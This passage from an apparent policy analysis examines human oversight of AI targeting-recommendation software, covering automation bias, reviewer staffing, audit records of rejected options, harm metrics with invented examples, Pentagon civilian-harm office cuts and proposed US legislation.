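Cummings suggests having as few people as possible take part in each decision, because members of a group tend to feel less responsible than people who work alone, an effect psychologists call "social loafing". Two reviewers who know about each other might each rely on the other to find a mistake. Having each record a separate judgement with reasons may help, but the evidence on accountability conflicts. Cummings cites a flight simulation in which people who had to justify their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias, whereas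 the hiring experiment in Romeo and Conti's review found no significant effect.

### Training with deliberately faulty suggestions

In the life-support experiments, students who had seen the software fail once were much less likely to follow its next mistake, which supports including some deliberately wrong suggestions in operator training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends the same training for doctors, along with an independent first assessment and a pause when the AI contradicts what they see at the bedside, but it does not test the training.

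Telling people that the software makes mistakes seems to do less. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants classified images by their share of dark and light cells, with help from software that was always wrong about one kind of image. On those images, the error rate was 32% for people who had been warned, 35% for people who used the software without a warning, and 4% for people who didn't have the software. The warning helped more in a later phase, which tested whether people had adopted the software's mistake. The error rates in that phase were 15%, 24% and 6%, in the same order.

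Training should include both false targets, such as a school labeled "barracks", and true reports of civilians that look like false alarms. Practicing only with false targets could teach operators to distrust everything, including warnings about civilians. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, and note that Tesla drivers received new functions in software updates without any training or testing. Operators should probably have to requalify when their targeting software changes.

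Planting faulty suggestions in live work would test people under real conditions, but a planted target that went unnoticed could get somebody killed. An army should do this only if the system cannot pass the planted target to a unit that could attack it.

### How many reviewers 1,000 suggestions need

Suppose the software suggests 1,000 targets a day and a proper check takes 20 minutes. Checking them all would take about 333 hours a day, or 16.7 hours for each person on a team of 20.

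| Arrangement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 20 minutes per suggestion | 16.7 hours of checking each |
| 20 reviewers, eight hours of checking each | Only 9.6 minutes per suggestion |
| 20 minutes per suggestion, eight hours each | 42 reviewers |
| 20 minutes per suggestion, six hours each | 56 reviewers |
| Two separate 20-minute reviews, six hours each | 112 reviewers |

Six hours of checking allows 18 cases per shift. Romeo and Conti report that heavy workloads and time pressure increase overreliance, which is the reason for a limit of this kind. Their review does not give a safe number of cases, so an army would have to find one by measuring how many planted errors its reviewers miss as a shift goes on.

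Limiting the number of cases per reviewer creates a backlog. With 20 reviewers and 18 cases each, staff would check 360 of 1,000 suggestions and leave 640. The limit protects civilians only if those 640 stay off the list of approved targets until someone checks them. Reviewers should also group suggestions that could serve the same purpose and check them together. If they start with the highest military value instead, they may check the station today and the bridge next week, and the operator would have nothing to compare with the station.

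### Whether careful review gives up the advantage of speed

The argument against all this is that an army buys such software to act faster than its enemy. An army that checks for 20 minutes when its enemy does not may find that launchers have moved and commanders have escaped. War on the Rocks accepts that this reasoning isn't necessarily wrong, and that no army can work at machine speed while keeping its present form of oversight. It estimates from the pace of American strikes on Iran that there were about 86 seconds for each decision.

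The article proposes redesigning the oversight. Software could look up precedents, flag allies' concerns, or act as a "live red team" that attacks every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The article presents no test of such a system and concedes that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The Vals AI tests are also a reason for caution, and a software red team would probably work better with records the first program had not used.

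The 86-second figure also overstates the problem, because it assumes that one person makes every decision, one after another. If 56 reviewers work at the same time, each suggestion can get 20 minutes and the army still gets through 1,000 a day. Checking every suggestion twice would take 112 reviewers. Adding them to the 20-person Maven team that Vice Admiral Whitworth described would make 132 people, less than 7% of the old 2,000-person targeting cell. The comparison is rough because the old cell did more than review targets, but it suggests that an army could assign a small share of the staff it saved to checking and keep most of the gain.

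Adding reviewers can't shorten the delay to any single attack. A delay of twenty minutes may be too long when a launcher is firing on a town, and such targets need a faster procedure with fewer options on the screen. Fixed buildings are seldom so urgent. American staff could have checked the school in Minab long before the war without delaying any strikes.

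## Checking afterwards whether the least harmful option was chosen

The damage from an attack doesn't show which other targets the army could have chosen. Investigators who find six civilian casualties at the rail station can't tell that the road bridge was on the same screen and offered the same delay with an expected harm of 1.2. To judge the choice, a commander, legal adviser or outside reviewer needs a record of the available targets that was made before the attack.

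### What the record must contain

| Entry | Example from the invented case | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the attack | Delay supplies for six days | Which options offered a similar advantage |
| Every option shown, in order | Station, bridge, warehouse, crossing | Whether a less harmful option was available |
| Options the software removed | 12 below the value threshold | Whether the list left out real alternatives |
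| Estimates at the time | Station 6.2, bridge 1.2 | Whether the choice fitted the figures |
| Age of the data | Warehouse picture three years old | Whether anyone could rely on the label |
| Warnings and responses | Tents by the bridge, sent for checking | Whether somebody dismissed a warning |
| Time spent on each option | Four minutes on the bridge, 20 seconds on the station | Whether there was time to compare them |
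| Choice, reason and name | Bridge, same delay for less harm | Who decided, and why |

The rejected options matter most in a later review. A file might accurately describe the station as a verified military objective with six expected casualties, which a commander judged proportionate. The attack could still break the target selection rule if the file leaves out a bridge that offered a similar military advantage with less danger to civilians.

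The system should save a copy of what the operator saw, because staff may correct the database later. A reviewer who opened the current entry might find "relief store" where the operator had read "ammunition store", and blame the operator for ignoring a label that wasn't there.

Conflicting accounts of the Minab strike show why the record should include warnings. On one account, an analyst's note about changes at the site never reached the commanders. But Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) refers to reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. A log of what each person saw would show which happened. The army needs to connect its databases if the note never arrived, but that won't help much if commanders bypassed a warning.

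The time an operator spends on a file is harder to interpret. Some students in the life-support experiments followed wrong advice even after opening all the evidence against it, so a long time is weak evidence of careful judgment. A very short time is better evidence of a poor check, since nobody can study a week of traffic pictures in four seconds. The written reason can also become a stock phrase. This would be harder if the operator had to name the closest rejected option and explain what was wrong with it.

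American lawmakers have proposed record-keeping requirements but haven't settled what the records must contain. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require logs good enough for investigations and after-action reviews before the military could use AI to recommend targets for lethal operations. A bill by Senator Mark Kelly would make the military retain records of targeting decisions. Just Security objects that such proposals give little guidance on which records someone would need to reconstruct a decision. A headquarters might think it had complied if it kept the approved targets and deleted the rest of the list.

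### Two measures of the choices

The least-harm share is the proportion of decisions in which the operator chose the least harmful option. It should cover only decisions with at least two permissible options of similar military advantage, because otherwise there was nothing to compare.

The excess expected harm is the expected harm of the chosen option minus that of the least-harm option:

*E* = *H*(chosen) − *H*(least)

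Attacking the station instead of the bridge gives an operator an excess of 5 (6.2 − 1.2), while attacking the bridge gives an excess of zero.

A reviewer needs both measures. Suppose two operators each make 100 choices.

| Operator | Least-harm share | Excess in each other case | Total excess over 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5 | 25 |
| B | 80% | 0.2 | 4 |

Operator A chose the least harmful option more often than B, but A's choices add about six times as many expected casualties as B's. B may be treating nearly equal options as equal, which is a minor fault at most.

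Both measures cover only the options on the list. If the bridge never appeared on the screen, an operator who attacked the station could get a perfect score. The measures also depend on how staff group the options. If staff declare a five-day delay and a six-day delay too different to compare, the choice between them isn't counted. Both measures are also calculated from the estimates, so an operator who always picks the lowest figure has no measured excess, even if that figure is badly wrong.

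To test for these problems, a second analyst can regroup the options and re-estimate the harm for a sample of decisions, using only information available at the time and without knowing what the operator chose. Reviewers should count attacks on impermissible targets separately. Otherwise, an operator could improve their score by attacking the unverified warehouse, which has a displayed figure of 0.5.

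### What 91% can hide

Planted test cases avoid the problem of uncertain estimates, because the people who write them decide which option is the least harmful. Suppose operators work through 200 planted lists. In 160 of them, the top-ranked option is the least harmful, and operators choose it every time. In the other 40, a lower-ranked option is the least harmful, and operators choose it 22 times.

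| Planted cases | Number | Least-harm option chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked option is the least harmful | 160 | 160 | 100% |
| Another option is the least harmful | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| All | 200 | 182 | 91% |

A headquarters could report a success rate of 91%, but someone who always clicked the first entry without reading anything would score 80%. The 40 cases that required judgement were those in which the first entry was not the least harmful option, and the operators chose correctly in only 55% of them.

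The overall score also depends on the mix of cases. If the same operators had worked through 100 lists of each kind and done just as well on each kind, their overall score would have been 77.5%. So an army could raise its score by planting more easy cases.

The test still needs some easy cases. If the first entry were always wrong, operators would soon learn to skip it, and the test would measure only whether they had learned to do so. Some lists should also contain nothing the army may attack, so that the right answer is to reject every entry.

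The 55% comes from only 40 hard cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 69%. An army would need about 90 hard cases before new training and another 90 afterwards to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement from 55% to 75%.

Averaging the harm across all the lists can also mislead. If each of the 18 wrong choices was expected to cause 5 more casualties than the least harmful option, the total excess would be 90 expected casualties. That is 0.45 per list across all 200 lists, but 2.25 per list across those that required judgement.

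### What was known and what happened

Suppose the operator chooses the bridge and the attack hits a bus, injuring 15 people. If no feasible check would have revealed the bus, the choice was still right, because the station's expected harm was higher. Suppose another operator attacks the station when the bridge would have served equally well, and nobody is hurt because the late train was cancelled. That choice still carried an excess expected harm of 5.

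An army that investigates only attacks with many casualties would examine the operator who chose the bridge but not the one who chose the station. Reviewers should therefore also examine a random sample of decisions. If operators chose a more harmful option than necessary one time in ten, a random sample of 50 decisions would almost certainly include at least one of those choices. Reviewers should read the record before they learn the outcome, because anyone who knows about the bus will find it hard to imagine not expecting it.

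Judging a decision by what was known doesn't excuse an operator or an army that failed to look for more information. The duty to verify requires them to do everything feasible, so a reviewer should also ask what other databases held and what a quick check would have found.

Outcomes are more useful for judging the estimates. If an army carries out 100 attacks, each with an expected harm of 1.2 casualties, it should expect about 120 in total. If investigators find 300, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and staff should raise their future estimates. The outcomes still wouldn't show whether operators chose well between targets, because a rejected target has no outcome to count.

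This kind of correction requires an army to count casualties. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the American commander overseeing the war in Iran had said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. On the same day, the Pentagon's inspector general published an evaluation noting that the military had stopped funding a database that could have helped.

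### The Pentagon's civilian-harm institutions

The database was part of a plan the Pentagon released in August 2022, after press reports on botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria. According to Just Security, the plan placed teams at the regional commands to assess civilian harm and analyse the civilian environment. It also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training, research and data.

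The DoD Inspector General (2026) examined the plan's 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, but it had fully met none by the plan's deadline at the end of September 2025. The causes included slow hiring and the steering committee, which didn't name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. The evaluation records no committee meetings after that month.

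In February 2025, the Army's leadership and the Pentagon's policy office each proposed abolishing or sharply reducing the Center. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The Army ended funding for the data platform, which was due to start standardising reports of civilian harm in October 2025. It also stopped funding instructors at a school that trained "red teams" to challenge plans, partly to catch misidentified targets.

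The DoD Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The Center was supposed to use the platform for three of the nine purposes the law gives it. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the Center still had full-time staff and so met the law, and saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff disputed several of the findings, but the inspector general said the Joint Staff had supplied no further evidence. The evaluation's two recommendations were still unresolved when it was published.

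ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that the whole programme was cut from just under 200 people to about two dozen. The Center shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, according to official figures that Opinio Juris cites. ProPublica puts Central Command's original team at 16 people, while other reports put it at ten.

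Senior officers had advised against this. When Hegseth offered 11 commands a choice of a 65% cut, a small office in Washington or abolition, nine chose the 65% cut and two asked to keep the full programme. Central Command warned that cutting its team would increase the risk of misidentified targets. In April 2026 the policy chief proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff.

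More staff would help only if they could see how operators choose targets. Before the cuts, the Center gave basic training to 212 people, but its former head of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that it has since had little influence on operations and has seen little of them. According to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, remaining staff said they were not allowed to investigate incidents such as the Minab strike.

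The Pentagon reports that the Center also developed a layer of information about civilians for Maven, and that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. Opinio Juris replies that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy. The assistant could be very useful if it finds as many errors as the slower process did, but dangerous if it finds fewer.

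Record-keeping was weak before the cuts. In 2021 the inspector general found that Central Command's reviews of civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions, and that incomplete files kept it from showing that its units had followed policy. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures to find out whether the 2022 plan was working, but the Pentagon did not agree. The data platform would have stored reports of harm and lessons learned, but the inspector general's description of it does not mention the targets that operators rejected.

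Less information is available about other countries. The Pentagon planned to assess how its allies prevent and respond to civilian harm, including their past record, but didn't finish the framework until October 2024. The regional commands could not complete all the assessments by the 2025 deadline. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* urges allied governments to agree now on which judgements people should still make, but describes no national system for auditing those judgements. Allies could start by agreeing on a common record, so that a British reviewer could see which options an American headquarters had rejected in a joint operation.

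### Testing before use

Reviews after an attack come too late for the people it killed, so some lawyers want proof before an army uses the software. Opinio Juris argues that states should have to show that a system can operate within the law of war, and should test the model together with its data, screen, operators, command structure and pace of work. AI companies' safety tests generally leave out both the law of war and military decision support.

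Testing the software alone can miss how it affects the operator's choice. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that certain systems that use force make errors no more often than trained people do. Early versions of Maven would have failed a standard like that. Just Security reports that Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, and 30% of the time in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts. But a program could identify every tank correctly and still lead operators to a more harmful target by ranking it first.

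The planted cases could test the whole arrangement. Suppose a second group of operators works through the same 200 lists without the ranking and finds the least harmful option in 85% of the 160 easy cases and 80% of the 40 hard ones. They would choose correctly in 168 cases, or 84%, compared with 91% for the group with the ranking.

With these invented figures, the ranking helps overall but causes more mistakes in the hard cases. It stops helping if fewer than 62.5% of real lists have the least harmful option at the top. If only half do, operators would choose correctly 77.5% of the time with the ranking and 82.5% without it. The army would therefore have to find out how often military value and low civilian harm coincide in the places where it fights. It should also compare the excess harm, since one group's mistakes may be much worse than the other's.

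Gillibrand's bill would require realistic testing, a legal review and a senior official's written approval before the military could use AI to recommend lethal targets. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence. Just Security notes that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of the civilian harm a system might cause, and that few provide for reports on operators who rely on it too much.

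Congress has taken up parts of these proposals in its annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on military AI on 10 June, while also urging the Pentagon in the same text to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Senate version would set up a repository of failures and train operators to question the software's output. The House version would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to software for developing and recommending targets (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). As of 17 November, the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

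Witnesses told a congressional hearing in September that a person's approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). They also discussed auditing decisions afterwards and the difficulty of telling whether AI contributed to a harmful strike. The witness list in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* names five people from human rights groups and research institutes but nobody from the Pentagon, which holds the records that could show whether these concerns are justified.

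Some critics also want a rule for suspending software. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes that if there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, a system should not be used in comparable missions until an independent review has examined the data and approvals. He also calls for a public explanation of the system's role. The ICRC has recommended re-testing or suspending systems when doubts arise about their reliability or lawfulness.

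Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team may stop releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed "error budget". An army that suspended a system only after a disaster would miss one that adds one unnecessary casualty to each of 100 attacks. The army could also suspend a system when operators' success in the hard planted cases falls below a level set in advance. It would need a tested alternative ready, because staff could otherwise return to a slower method and make more mistakes.
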